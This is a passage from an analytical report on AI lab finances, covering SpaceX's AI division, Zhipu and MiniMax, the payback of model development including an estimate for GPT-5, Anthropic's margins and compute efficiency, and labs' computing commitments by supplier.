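The listing documents include the division's results from before the purchase. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) gives the figures for 2024, and New Space Economy (2026) gives those for 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, the loss and capital spending figures come from Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, and the revenue figure comes from myainews, a weaker source. SiliconANGLE (2026) and S&P Global (2026) cover the second quarter, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) covers the third. The annual figures come from audited accounts, but the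 quarterly figures are unaudited, including those in SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

| AI division, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 2.62 | 3.20 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating result | −1.56 | −6.36 | −2.5 | −1.26 | about +0.4 to +1.0 (estimate) |
| Capital spending | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Capital spending per dollar of revenue | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |

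The AI division's third-quarter operating result is an estimate, made by subtracting the other divisions' results from SpaceX's total. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put the total operating profit at $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from the division that runs the Starlink satellite internet service. That leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. By the same method, the rocket division lost about $0.6 billion in the second quarter. The AI division made about $1.0 billion in the third quarter if the rocket division lost that much again, or about $0.4 billion if it broke even.

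An estimate based on the division's costs gives a similar result. Costs averaged $2.4 billion a quarter in 2025, and EconoTimes reports that they were $4.6 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That would put them at about $7.0 billion, leaving a profit of roughly $0.6 billion. The division could still have made a loss if the rocket business had an unusually good quarter, but a small profit is more likely. Even a profit of $1.0 billion would recover less than a tenth of what the division had lost since the start of 2024.

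### What the division sells

In 2025, 58% of the division's revenue came from advertising, mostly on X. Revenue grew by $581 million that year, of which $365 million came from subscriptions to X and Grok and $116 million from advertising. The division had not yet built a large business selling AI to companies.

That changed in the second quarter of 2026, when new contracts to rent out computing capacity brought in $1.6 billion, or 63% of the division's revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that one customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter. That is about $1.5 billion, so nearly all of the new rental income may have come from one competing lab.

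By the third quarter, advertising had fallen to 7% of the division's revenue. SpaceX reports the other $7.02 billion under a single heading, "solutions and infrastructure", which covers computing rentals, Grok, subscriptions and the coding tool Cursor, whose maker SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new rental contracts, Cursor and wider use of Grok, but didn't say how much each contributed, so the division's results don't show whether Grok makes money. The lab could be losing as much as before while the rental business earns enough to cover the losses.

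The analyst Craig Moffett argued in October that the AI building boom ultimately needs paying customers outside the technology sector. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX doesn't disclose which industries its computing customers are in. If most are other AI labs, the computing division's profit depends on how long those labs can keep paying, and some still rely on investors' money.

### Owning the data centres

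SpaceX also reports adjusted EBITDA for the division. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and the adjusted version usually also excludes the expense of share-based pay. On this measure the division lost $1.24 billion in 2025, compared with an operating loss of $6.36 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 it had positive adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

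EBITDA can make a lab that owns its computers look much more profitable than one that rents the same hardware for the same work. When SpaceX trains a model on its own chips, most of the cost appears as depreciation, which EBITDA leaves out. When Anthropic rents similar chips under a service contract, the rent is an ordinary running cost, which EBITDA deducts. Operating profit deducts both depreciation and rent, so it is the fairer comparison.

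However, operating profit up to September probably left out much of the cost of SpaceX's recent AI investment, because depreciation starts only when a data centre is ready for use. SpaceX spent about $40 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in the first nine months of 2026, nearly four times the division's revenue. If those assets last five years on average, depreciation will add about $2 billion a quarter to costs once they are all in use, at least twice the estimated third-quarter profit. The new capacity should also bring in more revenue, but SpaceX has to find customers for it.

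*SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the whole company expects its spending on equipment and buildings to keep rising, from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to $35–40 billion in the fourth. AI accounted for 84% of the third-quarter total. At that share, the AI division would spend roughly $29–34 billion in the fourth quarter, around four times its third-quarter revenue.

SpaceX has set a company-wide revenue run-rate target of $100 billion by the end of 2026, according to S&P Global. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $58 billion, so sales would have to rise by about 70% within months to reach the target. Management expected AI cloud services to contribute most of the near-term growth.

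### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, is best known abroad for the video generator Hailuo and for Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters. Their Hong Kong prospectuses, published at the end of 2025, contain audited figures for 2024 and part of 2025.

| | Zhipu, 2024 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 | MiniMax, 2024 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 |
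|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 312 million yuan | 191 million yuan | $30.5 million | $53.4 million |
| Gross margin | 56% | 50% | 12% | 23% |
| Research and development | 2.20 billion yuan | 1.59 billion yuan | $189 million | $180 million |
| Net loss | 2.96 billion yuan | 2.36 billion yuan | $465 million | $512 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 2.47 billion yuan | 1.75 billion yuan | $244 million | $186 million |

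Zhipu and MiniMax were much smaller than their American competitors. Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2025 was about $27 million, while Anthropic's was about $1.2 billion. Zhipu's research spending was more than eight times its revenue in that half-year, and MiniMax's was more than three times its revenue in the nine months to September.

Zhipu's gross margin is higher than OpenAI's 43% for 2025, but the two companies sell different things. About 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own computers. Those customers pay for the machines that run the models, so Zhipu's cost of revenue includes little spending on inference. Its smaller cloud business, which resembles OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses, had a gross margin of about zero.

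MiniMax's overall margin also combines two businesses with very different margins. In the first nine months of 2025, its consumer apps brought in about 71% of revenue at a gross margin of about 5%, while its sales to developers and businesses had a gross margin of about 69%. OpenAI has a similar problem with its free users, on a much larger scale.

Like Anthropic's, the two companies' net losses include charges for the rising value of investors' stakes. Chinese start-ups often sell investors preferred shares that the company may have to buy back if it fails to list. Both companies use international accounting standards, which treat these shares as a liability. GAAP often treats such shares differently, so an American company with the same investors could report a much smaller net loss. The adjusted losses exclude these charges and share-based pay, so they are closer to an adjusted operating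 loss.

MiniMax's adjusted loss fell from about $8.00 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $3.50 in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu's rose from $7.90 in 2024 to $9.20 in the first half of 2025. Zhipu's first-half figure is probably worse than its full-year figure, because its sales have tended to come late in the year, as they do at many companies that install software for large organisations.

### Why Google and Meta don't publish an AI profit

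Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta break down their results only by the divisions their managers use to run the business. Alphabet's three are Google Services (which includes search, YouTube and most subscriptions), Google Cloud, and a group of smaller ventures. Subscriptions to Google's Gemini models count towards Services revenue, while sales of Gemini access to businesses through the cloud count towards Cloud revenue. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general-purpose models outside all three divisions, with other company-wide costs, so it appears separately from the revenue those models bring in.

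Meta has even less AI revenue to report separately. Its apps, including Facebook and Instagram, form one division, and its headsets and glasses form another. Most of its AI work supports the apps, where better models can keep people scrolling for longer and help advertisers find buyers. Meta earns money from this work by selling advertisements and does not charge customers for the model.

Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem. Suppose a search company spends $10 billion a year on AI and sells $3 billion of AI subscriptions. Its advertising revenue rises by $12 billion, and its managers think AI caused somewhere between $2 billion and $10 billion of the increase. The result for the AI business is then somewhere between a $5 billion loss and a $3 billion profit. To narrow that range, the company would have to know what its advertising sales would have been without AI,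 including how many users it would have lost to ChatGPT.

Alphabet's and Meta's accounts show how much AI spending they can afford. In 2025 Alphabet made an operating profit of about $129 billion and Meta about $83 billion, after paying for their AI research. OpenAI's operating loss that year, $20.9 billion, was about 16% of Alphabet's profit.

### Competing on price

A company with large profits from other businesses can sell AI cheaply for longer than a lab that depends on investors. Suppose a lab charges $100 for a batch of tokens that costs $60 to serve, and spends the other $40 on research. A rival funded by advertising cuts its price for the same work to $60, which still covers its inference costs, and can pay for research from its advertising profits. If the lab matches that price, it has to raise all of its research money from investors, who may be less willing to invest now that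 the lab earns nothing on its sales.

Developers that publish their models' weights put similar pressure on prices. Zhipu and MiniMax have released many of their models this way, and any cloud company can run them without paying for the research. Competition between these companies tends to push the price towards the cost of inference.

Google has reasons to avoid a price war, though. Chips it uses to serve cheap tokens aren't available to cloud customers who would pay more. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, so it would lose as both shareholder and supplier if low prices damaged Anthropic. A lab can also charge more than its rivals as long as customers think its model does the job better. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 despite competition from much richer companies.

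SpaceX is in a weaker position than Google or Meta. It has a profitable business to help pay for AI, but it still needs outside capital. Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion in the third quarter, about a seventh of what the AI division spent on equipment and buildings. SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it listed in June (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Analysts cited by Gerut expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

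### The developers side by side

The last column of the table scales each period's revenue up to a year, because the companies don't all announce comparable run rates. The Chinese companies' losses are adjusted net losses, which would be larger if they included share-based pay.

| Developer and period | Audited | Revenue, $ billion | Operating loss per dollar of revenue | Revenue at a yearly rate, $ billion |
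|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | No | 1.2 | $1.80 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | 13.1 | $1.60 | 13.1 |
| SpaceX's AI division, 2025 | Yes | 3.2 | $1.99 | 3.2 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | Yes | 0.027 | $9.20 (adjusted) | 0.05 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Yes | 0.053 | $3.50 (adjusted) | 0.07 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | No | 17.0 | $0.03 | 67.8 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | No | 10 | $1.35 | 40 |
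| SpaceX's AI division, third quarter of 2026 | No | 7.6 | probably a small profit | 30.2 |

The latest announced run rates are higher than the last column for both Anthropic, at about $81 billion, and OpenAI, at about $50 billion.

In 2025 all five developers spent far more than they earned. The two smallest lost the most per dollar of sales, as one would expect if staying near the frontier requires a large research budget regardless of revenue. Growth can then reduce the loss per dollar quickly, as it did at Anthropic, but it doesn't always. SpaceX's AI division lost $0.60 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and more than three times as much in 2025, because its costs grew much faster than its sales.

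By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division were both near break-even on operating profit. Anthropic got there mainly by selling its own models, while SpaceX relied heavily on renting computers to other labs. OpenAI is a closer comparison for Anthropic, because both sell mainly their own models and rent most of their computing.

Adding the developers' revenues together would overstate how much customers spend on AI. If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays SpaceX $30 of that for computing, the two companies report $130 of revenue between them, although the business spent only $100.

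## Does an AI model earn back what it cost to develop?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that each AI model can make money over its life even while its developer reports growing losses. Anthropic's 2026 accounts give the argument some support. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025, probably earned back less than half of what the company spent on research in the four months before its release.

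### How profitable models can add up to a loss

GAAP requires companies to record nearly all research costs as expenses when they incur them, so a lab can't spread the cost of developing a model over the months in which it sells the model. Each year's accounts therefore set the income from one model against the cost of developing the next.

In Amodei's illustration, a lab trains a model for $100 million and earns $200 million from it the following year. The next model costs about ten times as much to train, so the lab reports a large loss in the year that its first model pays off. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued much the same.

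The invented lab below triples its training budget every year and sells each model for one year. Each model brings in four times what it cost to train, and half of that revenue pays for inference. The example leaves out all other costs.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model on sale | none | A | B | C |
| Revenue | 0 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Inference | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
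| Gross profit | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Training the next model | 1 (A) | 3 (B) | 9 (C) | 27 (D) |
| Lab's result | −1 | −1 | −3 | −9 |

Models A, B and C each earn twice what they cost to train, but the lab loses $14 billion over the four years because it has spent $27 billion on model D, which has no revenue yet.

Two numbers determine the result. Call the gross profit that a model earns per dollar of development cost m, and call the cost of the next model divided by the cost of the current one g. Then:

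- lab's result = (m − g) × development cost of the model on sale

In year 4 this gives (2 − 3) × $9 billion, a loss of $9 billion. A model pays for itself if m is above 1, but the lab makes a profit only if m is above g.

A restaurant chain that opens more branches every year can lose money for the same reason. But a branch may stay open for decades, while a frontier model often has only months to earn back its cost.

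### What would change the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time in year 4.

| Year 4, $ billion | Original | Training cost stops growing | Customers leave after six months | Price halves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue from model C | 36 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Inference | 18 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Gross profit | 18 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Model C's profit after its $9 billion training cost | 9 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
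| Training model D | 27 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| Lab's result | −9 | 9 | −18 | −27 |

If training costs stop growing, the lab becomes profitable immediately. Amodei describes this as one way the losses could end, with larger models no longer worth their cost and labs living off the income from existing models. The table probably overstates how profitable this would be because it covers only one year. If no lab can build a much better model, rivals will catch up, and customers will have less reason to pay a high price for model D.

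If customers leave for a rival's better model after six months, model C only just covers its training cost. If they move to the lab's own new model instead, the lab keeps their business but has to pay for a new model twice a year.

Halving the price reduces gross profit the most, because the cost of inference stays the same. The lab would then be selling every token at cost, so extra use wouldn't help. If the cost of inference also halved, customers would have to use twice as many tokens for the lab to get back to $18 billion of gross profit.

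### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5. They published their estimate with the research group Epoch AI in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising their figure for inference costs because of new information.

OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so one estimate of GPT-5's revenue uses the company's total sales between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December, including sales from older models such as GPT-4o. The estimate is about $6.1 billion, assuming revenue grew smoothly from just over $1 billion a month in July to $1.7 billion a month at the end of the year.

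The estimate of inference costs starts from a press report that OpenAI had a 33% margin after compute in 2025, which implies a bill of about $8.8 billion for the year. Allocating that bill in proportion to revenue and adding $200 million for other computing costs gives about $4.3 billion for GPT-5's period. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a gross margin of about 30%. Under varied assumptions, 90% of the estimated margins fell between 25% and 45%.

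The estimate then subtracts about $1 billion for staff who run and sell the models, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration. On these figures, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research and Microsoft's 20% share of revenue.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months between releasing o3, an earlier reasoning model, and releasing GPT-5. If that spending is taken as GPT-5's development cost, the model's gross profit covered about 40% of it. At the same rate of sales, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to cover the full amount. It had four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

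The four-month window is the weakest part of the method, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. A longer window would raise the cost by including work on the earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 built on. But some of the $5 billion paid for research that was useful for later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates its cost.

A much narrower definition would count only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 might well have been profitable by that definition, but the definition leaves out failed experiments, which are part of the cost of a successful model because a lab can't know in advance which ones will fail. Over time, the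 customers of one model or another have to pay for all of the research.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which came out after this analysis, show research costs of $19.2 billion for 2025, compared with the $15 billion Sevilla and colleagues estimated. They also show a gross profit of $5.57 billion, or 43% of revenue. The right-hand column below applies that margin to GPT-5's period and raises research spending in proportion.

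| GPT-5, $ billion | Epoch AI's estimate | Adjusted to the audited accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Gross margin | about 30% | 43% |
| Gross profit | about 2 | 2.6 |
| Research in the four months before release | about 5 | 6.4 |
| Share of research covered | about 40% | 41% |

The original estimates of gross profit and research spending were too low by similar proportions, so the conclusion hardly changes. The match is partly luck, because the two gross margins are calculated from different costs.

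### Which compute counts as cost of revenue

Much of a lab's compute is hard to classify as either cost of revenue or research, because the same chips can serve customers and train new models. Labs also run models as part of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and the lab trains it to favor the better ones, which uses a lot of inference that no customer pays for.

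Suppose a lab has $10 billion of revenue and spends $8 billion on chips. It uses half of the chips' time to serve customers and 30% for training. It keeps the other 20% free for busy periods and runs experiments on it when demand is low. If the lab counts this spare capacity as a cost of serving customers, its cost of revenue is $5.6 billion and its gross margin is 44%. If it counts the capacity as research, its gross margin is 60%. Its operating profit is the same either way. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the company filing the accounts decides how to classify each cost.

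The biggest classification problem at OpenAI is the cost of serving free users. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting by The Information that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, which left roughly $4 billion for free users. Microsoft's 20% share of revenue would add about $2.6 billion. Together these come to about $11 billion, far more than the $7.5 billion that OpenAI recorded as cost of revenue, so it must have recorded some of this spending under other categories.

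OpenAI's cost of revenue probably includes Microsoft's share. Microsoft's charges under marketing and administration were too small to include the share, and research would be an odd place to record it. Adding the share to inference for paying users gives $7.1 billion, close to the recorded cost of revenue. OpenAI therefore probably counts most free users' inference as marketing, as Sevilla and colleagues had guessed. But Microsoft's marketing charge was small, which is hard to reconcile with this unless other cloud companies served most free users.

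| OpenAI, 2025 | Cost of revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | Share of GPT-5's research covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As reported | 7.5 | 43% | 41% |
| Leaving out Microsoft's share | 4.9 | 63% | 60% |
| As reported, plus free users' inference | 11.5 | 12% | 11% |

The gross margin could be anywhere from 12% to 63%, but GPT-5 fails to cover the research in all three cases.

How costs are classified can change whether a margin seems to be rising or falling. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, as inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion. In the audited accounts, gross margin rose from 28% to 43%. The adjusted figure probably includes the cost of serving free users and leaves out Microsoft's share. Both trends could be real if OpenAI earned more from each paying customer while spending much more on free users.

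The research firm FutureSearch had predicted that OpenAI's margins would stay above 50% through 2025. It later concluded that they did on average across all models, but not for the newest ones. It attributed the higher average to cheaper, older models and business contracts. That would make GPT-5 less profitable than OpenAI's average.

### Anthropic's gross margin

Anthropic combines training and inference costs in one line, "compute and infrastructure", so outsiders can only estimate its gross margin. *Revenue per megawatt*, a post on an investor's blog, estimates the margin at −94% in 2024, when Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues mention a company projection of about 40% from December 2025.

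The margin was probably higher than that by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's total spending on compute was 48% of revenue that quarter, which would leave a margin of 52% even if none of the compute was for training. Because the margin excludes training compute, it would be higher the more of that spending went to training.

| Share of compute that serves customers | Margin after inference, Q2 2026 | Margin after inference, Q3 2026 |
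|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 25% | 88% | 85% |

22V Research (2026) roughly estimates that Anthropic's margin would be a little over 70% in the third quarter if it sells half of its compute to customers. *Revenue per megawatt* quotes a similar estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10–15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. That is a margin of 70–80%, but the $50 million seems to be a peak, so the average margin was probably lower.

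Anthropic's gross margin in 2026 is therefore probably well above the 43% OpenAI reported for 2025. Part of the gap may come from where the two companies record their partners' fees, and the figures are for different years.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic publishes the ratio of its revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs, which it calls "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts the ratio at about 0.4 in early 2025. The figures for the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 come from Tully, and the third-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The first-quarter figure is calculated from revenue and compute costs.

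| Period | Revenue per dollar of compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early 2025 | about $0.40 | about 250% |
| Q4 2025 | $0.69 | 145% |
| Q1 2026 | about $1.40 | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | $2.08 | 48% |
| Q3 2026 | $1.72 | 58% |

The ratio is good evidence that Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its largest cost. Because the ratio includes training costs, Anthropic can't improve it by reclassifying inference costs, as it could with gross margin.

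A ratio above 1 doesn't mean the company makes a profit, because the ratio leaves out pay, marketing and cloud companies' fees. In the third quarter, Anthropic would have needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even on operating profit. Without the $2.0 billion donation charge, it would have needed 1.5.

A higher ratio of revenue to compute spending doesn't always mean that the business is healthier. Suppose a lab with $10 billion of revenue spends $4 billion on inference and $4 billion on training, for a ratio of 1.25. If it cuts training to $1 billion, the ratio rises to 2.0, but the lab may have nothing competitive to sell the following year. Anthropic's improvement probably didn't come from cutting research, since its compute bill more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. However, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that bill was for training.

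Revenue accounting also affects the ratio. With cloud companies' fees deducted at the 2025 rate, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $15.7 billion and the ratio about 1.6. Leasing equipment could raise the ratio too. Part of the cost of a finance lease is interest, which companies report below operating profit, so it might not appear in compute costs.

The ratio fell in the third quarter mainly because compute became more expensive. Dina writes that TechCrunch linked the weaker margin to deals with smaller cloud providers and thought it was more likely to be temporary than lasting. That seems reasonable for the short-term compute, which Anthropic plans to replace. But if Anthropic's own prices keep falling, cheaper compute may not bring the ratio back above 2.

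### Did Anthropic's models pay for themselves?

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of Amodei's argument. From October 2025 to March 2026, the company spent about $6.4 billion on all compute. Over the next six months, its revenue exceeded its operating costs, which included developing later models, by $0.4 billion. Adding the cost of that development to the $0.4 billion gives what the models on sale earned.

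Suppose half of the earlier compute spending, $3.2 billion, went into developing the models that Anthropic sold in the later period. Those models earned that back if at least $2.8 billion, or 18%, of the later $15.4 billion compute bill went to new development. If all $6.4 billion went into developing them, the minimum share rises to 39%.

A lab that releases new models every few months very likely spends more than 18% of its compute on developing them, so Anthropic's recent models have probably earned back the cost of the compute used to develop them. The test leaves out researchers' pay, but including it would probably strengthen the result. Dina gives total staff costs of $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier, so the current pay to add back would be larger than the earlier pay the models had to recover. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic developed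 some of the models it sold in the summer during the spring, when it was already spending more.

### Research as a permanent cost

Sceptics such as Zitron reply that profit per model is misleading because a lab can never stop developing new models. If customers leave as soon as a rival has something better, research is a running cost like rent and should be counted when judging a lab's finances. When he published OpenAI's accounts, Zitron wrote that he wasn't sure how the company would find a way to "any kind of sustainability or profitability".

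The labs probably can't stop developing new models, given how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest ones. Lorica argues that cutting research might improve the company's margins for a while but would give competitors an opening. Anthropic seems to agree. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up its AI research, and it expects to lose to rivals if this doesn't work.

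But a company with a permanent research cost can still be profitable. Drug companies and chip designers always have to develop the next product, and many are very profitable because sales of current products more than cover that research. If the invented lab spent $27 billion on training every year, and each model kept earning twice its cost, the lab would make $27 billion a year. It loses money in the example because its research spending keeps growing faster than its gross profit.

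The sceptics' argument is much stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. With GPT-5, OpenAI earned about 40 cents of gross profit for each dollar it spent on research, so it would have lost money even if its research budget had stopped growing. There is little sign that this ratio has improved much since. If OpenAI's gross margin and research's share of its spending have stayed at their 2025 levels, it made about $4.3 billion of gross profit in the third quarter of 2026, after spending roughly $9 billion on research in the previous quarter.

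In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's gross profit covered nearly all of its research and other costs, so even by the sceptics' standard, operating profit, it was close to break-even. Whether it makes a profit from here depends mostly on how quickly it increases its research spending.

Amodei's argument also treats research spending as a choice, but competition may limit that choice. If one lab triples its training budget, the others may have to follow, even when each would earn more by holding back. A lab whose models all earn back their development costs could then keep losing money for as long as investors cover the losses.

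### Price cuts and open-weight models

A price cut takes a larger share of a lab's gross profit when its gross margin is thin. Suppose a lab cuts prices by 20% and its inference cost per unit of use stays the same. If its gross margin was 70%, its gross profit on usage that used to sell for $1 falls from 70 cents to 50, and it needs 40% more usage to earn the same gross profit. If its margin was 40%, that profit falls from 40 cents to 20, and it needs twice as much usage.

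Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million, which amounts to an average price cut of about 3.4%. If the lower prices brought in no extra use, the ratio of revenue to compute would have been 1.78 without them instead of 1.72, so they explain about a sixth of the ratio's fall from the second quarter. If half of Anthropic's compute serves customers, the cuts lowered its gross margin by only about one percentage point.

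Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put more pressure on prices. According to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks and cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Sonnet. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic's prices with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4-Pro during a promotion and planned to charge $3.48 afterwards, about a seventh of Anthropic's price.

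These gaps somewhat overstate the threat. Selected benchmarks may miss differences that matter in long, complicated tasks, where one mistake can waste hours of work. Part of the higher price also covers the cost of serving the model. One estimate in the LessWrong discussion is that a company might need to charge $10–25 per million output tokens to break even on requests with a million tokens of context, although shorter requests cost less to serve.

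Open-weight models probably hurt labs mainly by shortening the time in which they can charge a high price. No free model can match a new frontier model when it comes out, but some months later one can, and the lab has to cut its price or persuade customers to move to a newer model. The invented lab's model C then loses customers and has to sell at a lower price at the same time. Lorica expects more companies to find credible alternatives for at least some of their work as tools for customising models become simpler.

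Falling inference costs help the labs. 22V Research argues that new chips will produce many more tokens for the same electricity, so Anthropic's margins could grow even as its prices fall. It also expects Anthropic to sell a larger share of its compute to customers as its demand for training steadies. The advantage from better chips may not last, because rivals can buy them too and competition tends to make labs pass the savings on to customers.

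Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argued in March that labs were subsidising their prices and would eventually have to stop, because stock-market investors would demand wider margins. Its weaker claim, that customers' total spending has to keep rising, has held up better so far. Anthropic's average price fell in the third quarter, but its revenue rose by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more.

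## How much computing have the labs committed to buy?

By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase agreements and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. OpenAI's known computing contracts come to about $730 billion. Some of this money is due unconditionally, some is due only if suppliers deliver what they promised, and a lab could avoid some of it by giving three months' notice.

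### Kinds of promise

Labs get much of their computing through cloud purchase agreements, in which a supplier owns the chips and sells their use. Many set a minimum spend. Suppose a lab promises to spend at least $10 billion with a cloud company over five years but needs only $7 billion of computing. It still pays the other $3 billion, under a clause called a true-up. A take-or-pay contract similarly makes the lab pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether it uses it or not. Other agreements let either side leave after a notice period, so a contract valued over five years may bind the lab for only a few months at a time.

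A lease gives the lab control of particular chips or a particular building for a set period. A lab can also buy equipment outright, which takes more cash upfront but gives it an asset it can later sell. An option lets it take more capacity later without obliging it to. Some announcements create no obligation. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, with the binding terms still to be agreed.

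Under GAAP, a promise generally reaches the balance sheet only when the lab receives what it is paying for.

| Promise | Does the lab pay for unused capacity? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lease that has started | Yes | Balance sheet, as a liability |
| Lease signed but not started | Usually, once it starts | Notes to the accounts |
| Cloud agreement with a minimum | Yes, up to the minimum | Notes |
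| Cloud agreement with a notice period | Only until the notice ends | Notes, if at all |
| Equipment on order | Usually | Notes until delivery, then balance sheet |
| Option or letter of intent | No | Often nowhere |

Say a lab signs a five-year lease in 2026, at $1 billion a year, for a data centre that opens in 2028. The lab leaves the lease off its 2026 balance sheet but discloses $5 billion of future rent in the notes. When the data centre opens, the lab records a liability of about $4 billion, the value of those payments discounted at 8% a year, and an asset of about the same size.

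Commitments to buy computing don't affect run rate, which measures what customers buy from the lab. If Anthropic signed a $100 billion contract for computing tomorrow, its run rate would still be about $81 billion.

### Anthropic's commitments by supplier

The amounts below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and details of the equipment leases come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The technology analyst Nick Patience gave the figures for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies. The Akamai figure comes from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

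| Supplier | $ billion | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Equipment leases | 125.2 | Five years | Probably not |
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 – July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | May 2026 – 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 – June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
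| Nscale | up to 44.6 | – | Deal depends on financing Nscale hasn't found |
| Lambda | 34.9 | – | Yes, because Lambda missed a deadline |
| Akamai | 11.6 | Seven years | – |

These add up to $613 billion. The remaining $290 billion or so is probably mostly rent for data centre buildings and their power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that $451.2 billion of the total, about half, is for leases that had not started by 30 September.

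SpaceX will soon be Anthropic's most expensive supplier. Anthropic's first SpaceX contract cost $1.25 billion a month, according to Verdict's *anthropic secures spacex deal*. Later deals bring the total to about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined, by Sean's arithmetic.

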